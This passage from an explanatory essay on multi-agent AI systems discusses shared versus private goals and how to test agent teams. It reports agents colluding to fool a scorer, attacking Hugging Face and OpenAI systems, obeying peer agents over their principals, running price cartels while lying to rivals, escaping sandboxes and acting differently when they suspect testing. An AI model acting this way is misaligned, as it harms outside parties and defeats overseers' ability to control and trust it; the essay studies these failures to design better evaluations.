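
Bob also helped less when it had fewer turns for each task. When Choudhury and colleagues cut the number from 15 to 8, the rate of favours fell from 86 to 43 per cent. With 4 turns, Bob did no favours unless the instructions told it to help, in which case it did 87 per cent of them. Bob could therefore have helped in 4 turns but gave priority to its own task. An agent that helps when wb exceeds what it loses by helping would behave like this if w were small but positive, so Bob acted as if its objective were between a private one and a shared one.

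The two studies used different models and games, so they can't show that sharing a goal makes agents less helpful. Newer models may be more inclined to help. But the studies do show that an agent's assigned goal is a poor predictor of whether it will help another agent when it would give up almost nothing by helping.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents with separate tasks helped one another on a much larger scale while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

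About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes the attack as an offshoot of the agents' wider effort to help each other cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into parts of the company's own research systems.

Although the agents had separate tasks, they shared the goal of getting the automatic scorer to accept their answers, and a general way to fool it would help every agent that used it. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and only 21 expressed a wish to help their peers or strengthen the group. Most of the agents could therefore cooperate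 without giving up their own goals.

Selfishness doesn't explain everything the agents did. METR did not notice any of them free-riding, as selfish agents do in the public goods game. Some even ran experiments that could ruin their own task and would produce information useful only to the others.

Many of these volunteers thought they had already lost their chance of passing, so they felt they were giving up little. One agent that still had a large budget agreed to end its run early after others pressed it. But the agent that had proposed one kind of risky experiment dropped its own version minutes before submitting its task, because it judged the gain too small for the risk. Like Bob, these agents gave some weight to the interests of others, but often less than to their own.

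Other agents behaved more as if they had changed principals. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected resources that might be useful to the group. One agent hesitated over an action it considered unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, although no person had given the second agent any authority over it.

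Group membership did not determine what every agent did. Some read the messages, recognised an attack and left. Others objected to particular tactics, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not implemented this check, and most of them already had an answer that would have passed. This makes it hard to classify agents by the goals their behavior reveals, because behavior depends on beliefs as well as goals. An observer who looked only at what the attack achieved would struggle to see why the agents carried it out.

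### What caused the agents to form a group?

The messages and transcripts firmly establish that the agents communicated, divided up the work and attacked another company. They also show that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. METR's figures for the agents' motives are less certain, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. The AI agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. Nearly all the rest ran on an internal research model.

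The impossible tasks clearly contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A selection effect makes it hard to say how common the tendency is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 took part in the exchange. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. More than 90 per cent of the agents active in the exchange before the attack joined it, but we can't infer from this what an average agent would have done.

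OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them. It believes this training taught agents to communicate in settings where they should have worked alone, though this is a conjecture. As evidence, it reports that unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that led to the research model.

That rise shows that something in training encouraged the habit, but there are at least two possible explanations. Agents may have carried over the habits of a subagent, which normally does well to accept requests from its team. Or they may have learned during ordinary training that sharing answers earns higher rewards. A developer could address the first cause by changing how it trains subagents, but if the second is right, agents might relearn the habit whenever sharing helps them score well. Anderson considers the subagent explanation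 less worrying.

METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and mentions only that one researcher thought training in collaboration could explain why agents followed one another's requests. Anderson reports similar behaviour in another developer's agents. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute. He thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, but this is unconfirmed, so the case doesn't yet favour either explanation.

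The agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure also depended on their setup, so it was not a fixed goal. In a later test, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, and this tendency fell, by a factor of more than 100 in the largest drop. The developer's choice of safeguards therefore mattered a great deal, whatever the training had done.

### What different rewards teach

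Training can reward agents for their joint result, for their individual results or for beating one another. Suppose a buying subagent can pass a spare lead to another without losing any quotes itself, and the lead brings the other subagent four extra quotes. If training rewards the total number of quotes, the helper's reward rises by 4. If it rewards each subagent's own quotes, the helper's reward doesn't change. If it rewards a subagent's own quotes minus the other's, the helper's reward falls by 4. The three schemes give the other subagent's quotes weights of 1, 0 and −1 in the helper's reward.

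An agent may keep habits it learned in training after its principal gives it a different goal. A subagent trained on joint reward might be too accommodating when it negotiates with the dealer's agent, and one trained to beat rivals might withhold leads from its own team. Such habits would explain why agents depart from their assigned goals, but nobody has yet traced o3's withholding or Bob's favours to a particular kind of training.

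Anderson expects each kind of reward to have its own side effects. Agents trained on joint reward may drop their own task too readily for one that a group assigns them. If training limits how much they can write, they may also learn to write messages too short for people to follow.

Rewards for individual contributions require a grader to decide who did what. Agents then gain by claiming credit for others' work, by letting others do the hard parts, or by hiding their own progress so that nobody else can build on it. Helping can also put an agent at a disadvantage, even when it takes no effort. If the grader credits the four quotes to the subagent that received the lead, the subagent that shared it looks worse by comparison.

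Competition encourages agents to exploit their rivals and seek power over them. Agents can also learn from it to resist influence in general. This resistance protects an agent from a dishonest supplier, but it may make the agent less willing to accept correction from its own principal.

Adding a grader that penalises bad behaviour may not fix these problems. If deception still brings a high reward when the grader misses it, training may teach agents to deceive more subtly.

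### Vending machines and cartels

The best evidence about competitive training comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals and tries to make as much money as it can. In *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Tangermann describes how an agent on Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel and congratulated itself when the price of bottled water rose to $3. It steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. It also sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

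This agent stuck to its assigned goal of making money, and the cartel did make money. Its conduct was objectionable because of the means it used, so someone who knew its goal could have foreseen a motive for the cartel, but could not have predicted from the goal alone whether the agent would act on it.

Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed the lying, cartels and threats to two parts of the models' training, one that taught them to run a business and one that taught them to resist agents that try to exploit them. Anthropic left both out when it trained Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

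The change suggests that training can alter how ruthlessly an agent pursues the same private objective. Because Anthropic removed both parts, the change doesn't show which one mattered or whether the behaviour needed both. Successive models also differ in other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparing two models that differ only in this training.

Anthropic had a good reason to train Claude to resist exploitation. In the single-player version of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier that had gone out of business, and it bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. An agent that represents a principal in a market has to recognise when others are taking advantage of it. But the training also seems to have made Claude better at taking advantage of others.

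### Design and prediction

The critic is right that assigned goals don't reliably predict conduct, but we still need them to identify failures to cooperate. The principal wanted o3's agents to maximize the group's total, yet they behaved selfishly and did not complete about 170 of the 204 possible tasks, which were worth $1.7 million in the game. If we classified them by their revealed goals instead, they would count as private-objective agents, and their withholding would no longer be a failure to cooperate on a shared goal.

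The same applies to Bob. Editing a file for a blocked colleague would be good work in a team without a review rule. It was a failure here because the principal had separated the agents' tasks and put a reviewer between them. The distinction between shared and private objectives is therefore still useful for describing a system's design, because an analyst needs to know what the principal wanted from the agents to recognise a failure.

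The distinction between shared goals and private objectives can't predict how agents will behave without evidence about the particular model. It predicts how agents respond to a change in incentives better than how they behave at the start. Nobody could have deduced from the instructions that o3 would reach only 17 per cent of the possible total, but a private reward for sharing raised its output, as theory suggests. Likewise, Bob's favours became safer under a penalty and stopped when turns were short.

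Even this weaker kind of prediction sometimes fails. The bonus had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4, and the checking agents that colluded for points often kept colluding after the points stopped. In the turf war, some agents abandoned their users' instructions because they had lost a tournament that no user had approved.

An analyst can start from the assigned goals and then ask how much harm would result if the agents didn't follow them. In the company's buying team, if a subagent keeps a lead to itself, the company loses a few quotes. A negotiating subagent that is too helpful to the dealer's agent could do far more harm. If the dealer's agent says it can't finish its task without knowing how much the company is willing to pay, the subagent might tell it.

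## How should each setting be tested?

A tester has to decide which agents to include, what to compare them with and what to count, and the answers depend on whether the agents share a goal. For example, testing only the company's four buying agents would not reveal that the negotiating subagent gives away the company's limit, because no teammate would use it against the company. If the test included only that subagent and a sales agent, it would not show that the orchestrator had dropped a requirement before the talks began.

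| Choice | Agents that share a goal | Agents with private objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tested | The whole team | One principal's agent, then the group it joins |
| Partners | The teammates it will work with | Varied agents it has never met, some of them dishonest |
| Baseline | The best achievable team result, and one agent with the same task and budget | The Pareto frontier, and what each principal would get without a deal |
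| Score | One total, plus any limits that the total leaves out | A separate result for each principal |
| Whose welfare counts | The owner's, and that of people the work affects | Every principal's, and that of outsiders |
| Who can see the logs | The owner can see all of them | Each principal can see only its own agent's |

### What to compare a team with

Ideally, a tester measures how far a team falls short of V*, the expected reward of the best joint policy, but this is possible only for tasks with a known best solution. Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing the team with a single agent, with human teams and with its own earlier results. The single-agent comparison matters most to someone deciding whether to build a team, and the agent needs the same information, tools and budget as the team. If a team uses five million tokens, a single agent that stops after one million is a weak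 baseline, since it could have used the other four million to check its work or start again.

A team of agents can score only slightly higher than a single agent. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, the best single-agent set-up scored 83.73 per cent on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. A multi-agent set-up scored 86.57 per cent, which means it made about 17 per cent fewer mistakes. Whether teamwork caused the improvement depends on how much more computing the team used.

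The single agent and the team should also be graded by the same rules. Anthropic found that some BrowseComp answers came from unintended solutions. It marked three of the single agent's answers wrong without a second attempt, but reran 11 of the team's with the leaks removed, and eight were correct again. The difference hardly matters here, because three answers change the score by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

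In Anthropic's search for security flaws, the coordinating group's advantage over the lone agents depends almost entirely on how it is measured. The group found 266 flaws and the lone agents found 21, a ratio of nearly 13 to 1. Per million tokens, the group found 9.9 flaws and the lone agents found 3.2, a ratio of about 3 to 1. If only flaws in the core code count, the group's yield falls to about 5 per million tokens, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable. This comparison is a little unfair to the group, because it still counts the tokens the group spent searching outside the core code.

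None of these ratios isolates the benefit of coordination. The lone agents had no forum, but they also had to search where Anthropic told them to, while the group could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. A cleaner test would give 45 agents the same freedom and budget but no way to communicate.

Nobody knows how many flaws the code contained, so V* is missing too, but the overlap between the two methods allows a rough estimate. The group found 12 of the lone agents' 21 flaws, or 57 per cent. If it was equally likely to find any flaw in the core code, then the roughly 133 it found there were also about 57 per cent of the total, which puts the total near 233. The true number is probably higher, because agents on the same model tend to notice the same flaws, which makes the overlap larger than it would be for independent searches.

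Flaws per token is a sensible measure for a company that pays for a search, but it may understate how dangerous a coordinated group of attackers would be. Anderson points out that a lone agent can find a flaw in one piece of code, but real attacks often need more than that. A group can take more actions before defenders respond, and one agent can tell another what kind of flaw to look for, which helps them combine several flaws into one attack. To assess that danger, a tester would have to compare how quickly groups and lone agents complete whole attacks.

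A score with no natural scale is easier to interpret against two baselines than against one. In its experiment with the lying scout, Anthropic compared listeners with a policy that accepts every report and one that has information about who lies, and measured how much of the gap between the two each listener closed. Suppose the first policy chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. A listener that scores 84 per cent has closed 24 of the 30 points, or 80 per cent of the gap.

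### Putting a number on an attack

A shared goal also lets a tester measure how much damage an attack does. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a test environment in which agents hold private information and communicate through shared message boards. In one scenario, ten agents schedule meetings. Each meeting's owner picks one of ten time slots, and each attendee prefers certain slots and considers some meetings more important than others. In another scenario, eight agents decide when to run household appliances to keep total demand within a sustainable supply.

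Every scenario has a joint objective F(x) = Σ fᵢ(x), where x lists all the agents' choices and each fᵢ scores one part of the result, such as whether a meeting suits an attendee. The researchers rescaled F so that 0 is the worst possible result and 100 the best. They ran the task with and without an attack and measured the harm as the difference between the two scores.

Without an attack, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini scored 81.8 on the meetings task. With an adversarial agent in the group, they scored 81.7. When an outsider tampered with the messages, they scored 80.8 with one attempt and 79.1 with three. Scores typically varied by 5 to 10 points, so even the largest drop could be chance, and Nakamura and colleagues don't consider the drops significant. They still conclude that one adversarial agent is enough to misalign the whole system, which a loss of 0.1 points doesn't support. That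 claim would be much harder to check if the agents had no joint objective.

The score F does not measure other kinds of harm. In a separate attack, one agent got a second to reveal private information that a third had given it, although the second had been instructed not to. The attack retrieved the information with complete accuracy. F has no term for such leaks, and the agents could still schedule meetings just as well. A tester therefore has to list such prohibitions in advance and count violations separately.

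Tests also need a rule for scoring unfinished runs. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, often failed to make all the choices it was responsible for. Nakamura and colleagues left those runs out of the averages, although a household whose appliances never ran would count that as a failure. The exclusion may partly explain why GPT-4.1-nano got the highest score on the appliance task, 77.4 against 66.2 for the full-size GPT-4.1, though these scores varied a great deal.

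The method stops working when the agents don't share F. If the dealer's agent uses a false claim to raise the price from $900 to $950, the company loses $10,000 and the dealer gains $10,000, so the total doesn't change. Nakamura and colleagues leave competition and negotiation to future work.

### Familiar and unfamiliar partners

The owner of a team can test it with the same agents that will do the work. Reid and colleagues insist on this because a reworded prompt or a new tool can change how a group behaves, in effect creating a different agent. They also advise rewording the prompts slightly, without changing their meaning, to see whether the results hold.

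They also describe tests for particular weaknesses in a team. To measure conformity, a tester can show an agent invented answers from its peers and count how many it takes before the agent abandons a correct answer. To find shared blind spots, the tester can give every agent the same unfamiliar cases and see whether they make the same mistakes. The tester can also ask agents to predict what their teammates will do next, and frequent wrong predictions suggest that the agents misunderstand one another.

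An agent with a private objective will meet agents its developer has never seen, and copies of itself are poor substitutes for them in testing. If every agent in Project Deal had run on Haiku, the project would not have shown that Haiku gets worse prices from Opus.

Melting Pot, a suite of games from Google DeepMind for agents that learn by trial and error, addresses this by scoring the agents when they play alongside others they did not meet in training. Concordia, a later tool from the same line of research, lets language agents act in a world that an LLM narrates. Reid and colleagues mention this kind of "storyteller" as one way to simulate an environment. An LLM narrator makes new social situations easy to create, but it may let an implausible plan succeed.

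A good panel of test partners for the company's negotiating subagent would include stronger and weaker models, honest and dishonest negotiators, and some that refuse to compromise. The developer should hold a few back until the final test, so that nobody can tune the subagent to beat them.

The average result over such a panel can be misleading. Suppose the subagent gains $100 per laptop from each of nine dealers, but the tenth has found a trick that leaves the subagent with $1. The average is about $90, but once the other dealers hear of the trick, they have an incentive to copy it, and as they do, the average falls towards $1. Teammates would have no such incentive, so the worst result deserves more weight in a market than in a team.

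### Whose results to count

Counting completed deals is a poor way to measure how well agents with private objectives negotiate. Suppose the dealer can add a longer warranty that would cost it $20 per laptop and be worth $50 to the company. If they trade at $900 without the warranty, each gains $100. If they trade at $935 with it, each gains $115. The first deal falls $30 per laptop short of the Pareto frontier, although both firms might be pleased with it. In a simulation, the tester sets these values, so they can calculate the shortfall. Reid and colleagues warn that the frontier may be unknown in real problems, and that a high success rate can hide exploitation.

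An analyst can also measure how much a group loses because each agent pursues its own objective. One measure is the price of anarchy, which is the best possible total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. In the payoff table for the two buying subagents, the best total is 6. If the company scores each subagent on its own quotes, the only equilibrium has a total of 2, so the price of anarchy is 6/2 = 3. If it scores both on the total, the only equilibrium has the best total, so the price of anarchy is 1.

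The price of anarchy can be above 1 even when agents share a goal. If two drivers on an unmarked road each toss a coin to pick a side, neither can do better by changing alone, so this is also an equilibrium. They pass safely half the time instead of every time, so the ratio is 2.

The price of anarchy describes the game and doesn't predict what particular agents will do. In the public goods game, where the pot doubles, it is 2 for any group larger than two, but in the simulations by Willis and colleagues, groups of 4 did far better than groups of 64. Dividing the best possible total by the total the agents reached gives about 1.2 for groups of 4 and 1.9 for groups of 64. A test report should include this ratio alongside the price of anarchy. Both ratios require a payoff scale with a meaningful zero. If every payoff in the subagents' table were 10 higher, their incentives would be the same,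 but the price of anarchy would fall from 3 to 26/22, about 1.2.

Any total also depends on whose results it includes. If three dealers' agents all quote $1,000 per laptop, they get a perfect score on a measure based on their combined profit. If they compete until the price falls to $800, their profit is zero and their price of anarchy is infinite, the worst possible value. Adding the company's gain to the total doesn't expose the cartel either, because the four firms' combined gain is $40,000 at both prices. The cartel is visible only in the company's own gain, which is zero when laptops sell for $1,000 and $40,000 when they sell for $800.

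A single agent's score can hide harm to others in the same way. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench while it invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds. The teams in the AI Organizations study would have looked like an improvement if Shen and colleagues had scored only business value.

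### What the logs can show

The owner of a team can record every message, action and memory file, along with the reasoning agents write before they act. Reading all of it takes too long, so testers often use an LLM judge. Reid and colleagues recommend checking the judge against a human-labelled sample, and checking again whenever the tasks, the connections between agents or the underlying models change.

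The judge has to look at the whole team. Anderson cites a finding by Makins and colleagues that monitoring each agent's record separately fails when someone has split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. He also argues that a monitor should run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family, so that they don't fail together.

When agents work for different principals, each principal can see only its own agent's records and the messages the agents exchanged. The company can read the dealer's agent's claim that 50 machines are left, but can't see whether that agent had information showing the claim was false. In a simulation, the tester runs both agents and can compare each one's claims with the information it had. Once the system is in use, the company has to check claims against later facts, such as whether the dealer was still selling the same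 machine a week later.

### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues argue that tests before deployment can't by themselves make us confident that a group of agents is safe. They recommend four stages, each with more potential for harm than the last. The first uses simplified simulations. The second puts the agents in a sandbox, an isolated but realistic copy of their working environment. The third is a small pilot in real use with extra human oversight, and the fourth is full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the tester should find out why before going further.

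At each stage, the tester must also ask whether the test is valid, meaning that it measures what it should and supports the conclusion the tester wants to draw. Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity. Their guide covers only systems with a single owner, so the last column of the table extends their questions to agents that different principals control.

| Validity | Question | Added difficulty with several principals |
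|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the cases that matter? | Other principals can create cases the tester never considered |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with a trusted measure or with later outcomes? | The tester may never learn the other side's outcomes |
| Construct | Does the test measure what it claims to? | A high rate of completed deals may reflect a habit of giving in |
| External | Will the results hold outside the test? | The other agents may change or learn to exploit the tested one |
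| Consequential | What happens if people rely on the test and it is wrong? | The losses may fall on people who had no say in the test |

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the difference between simulation and real use. If the buying team orders unsuitable machines in 2 per cent of simulated purchases and the safety factor is 3, the company should plan for 6 per cent.

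Multiplying by three doesn't help when a simulation produces no failures, because the result is still zero. The tester can instead use the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate, which is about 3/N after N clean runs. After 300 clean runs, that limit is about 1 per cent, so the company should multiply it by three and plan for 3 per cent. Rare failures may not appear in ordinary runs, so Reid and colleagues advise testers to provoke them, for example by cutting off a tool or adding a faulty agent.

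Multiplying the failure rate measured in tests by a fixed factor does not give a safe estimate when the opponent can learn. Suppose the negotiating subagent reveals the company's limit in 1 per cent of simulated talks, only when the other agent phrases a question in a particular way. A dealer that discovers the phrasing can use it every time, raising the failure rate from 1 per cent to nearly 100.

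Testing in stages still makes sense when the agents have several owners, because it limits the damage from early mistakes, but the tester has much less control. In the simulation and the sandbox, the company can configure its own agents as it will deploy them, but it must guess how the dealer will configure its agent. The company encounters the dealer's real agent only in the pilot, where it can't restart that agent from the same point, insert a fault into it or read its memory. The dealer also has a good reason to treat a new customer well while the orders are small. A marketplace that hosted both firms' agents could offer a shared sandbox, but the dealer would still be free to use a different agent for the real sale.

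Even a tester who controls every agent may not see how they normally behave. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave it more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. The lower rate could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

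### What developers test now

System cards contain few multi-agent tests. In August 2026, Anderson wrote that the only multi-agent evaluation in them was Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. This omits the section on multi-agent search in Anthropic's November 2025 card for Opus 4.5 and the BrowseComp comparison in the Opus 4.6 card. But search tests measure how well a team works for one principal, not whether its members would collude with rivals or deceive another principal's agent. Anderson's broader complaint about the lack of tests for how groups are inclined to behave therefore still holds for these cards.

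Anthropic has published several more cards since then, including the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September. It describes tests of how the model behaves as an agent when it writes code or operates a computer, and of whether it follows planted malicious instructions. These tests examine the conduct of one agent, but they can be useful for a team, since a subagent that ignores planted instructions is harder to turn against the other agents.

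The card for Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi discusses the card's evaluations of biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and notes that METR tested an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the released one. These main categories are weak evidence about whether a long card also contains smaller multi-agent tests, so it isn't clear that practice has changed much since August.

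Developers are demonstrating much larger teams. BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system. In another demonstration, 1,000 agents took 30 hours to convert a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. These are impressive results for agents with a shared goal, but one success is enough for a demonstration. A test also has to count the failures and compare the team with a smaller one that has the same budget.

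### A test plan for the laptop purchase

To find out whether its purchasing system is ready to order the 200 laptops, the company could start with six simulated tests, three for the buying team and three for its dealings with suppliers.

| Test | What the testers vary | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Team or single agent | Four agents, or one with the same documents, tools and tokens | Total cost, missed requirements and unfinished purchases |
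| Lost requirement | Which department mentions the docking stations | Whether the final order fits them |
| False bank notice | Which subagent passes it on | Whether the system pays without calling the dealer |
| Bargaining | Twelve different sales agents, four of them kept back until the end | Each firm's gain, failed sales and the worst result |
| Secrecy | The company's limit, with the subagent's authority fixed at $920 | Whether the price rises with the limit |
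| Competing quotes | Whether three simulated dealers can see one another's quotes | The company's gain, and how dealers respond to a price cut |

The first test is whether a single agent buys suitable machines for the same total cost as a team. If it does, the company doesn't need the team and can avoid the risks of dividing the work.

The bargaining test needs a realistic target. If the testers draw both firms' limits at random between $600 and $1,200 and keep them private, even the best procedure without a subsidy captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains. Agents that capture 80 per cent are therefore doing nearly as well as they can. A buying team that got 80 per cent of V* would have more room to improve, because its members can tell one another everything.

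In the secrecy test, the subagent may pay up to $920 whether the company's limit is $1,000 or $1,200. If prices are higher when the limit is $1,200, knowledge of the limit is affecting the bargaining, either because someone leaks it or because the subagent gives in more easily. If prices have a standard deviation of $40, the company needs about 250 negotiations at each limit for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a $10 difference, which would cost $2,000 on the full order.

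Suppose the system makes no mistakes in 300 attempts with the false bank notice. With a safety factor of 3, the company should still plan for a 3 per cent chance that an attack succeeds. The payment is $180,000 at $900 per laptop, so each attempted fraud would cost the company $5,400 on average. Phoning the dealer is therefore still worthwhile, even though the agents passed the test.

The testers should then run the whole system, because a failure that begins in the sale can spread to the team. They could have a simulated dealer falsely claim that only 50 machines are left, and check whether the orchestrator learns that the claim came from the dealer.

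If these tests go well, the company can repeat them in a sandbox with its real purchasing software and imaginary money. It could then buy ten laptops from a real dealer, with an employee approving every payment, before letting the system order 200. The dealer may replace its sales agent without telling anyone, so the company should keep comparing prices and failed sales with those in the pilot. If the results suddenly get worse, it can lower the subagent's spending authority and run the bargaining and secrecy tests again with new partners.
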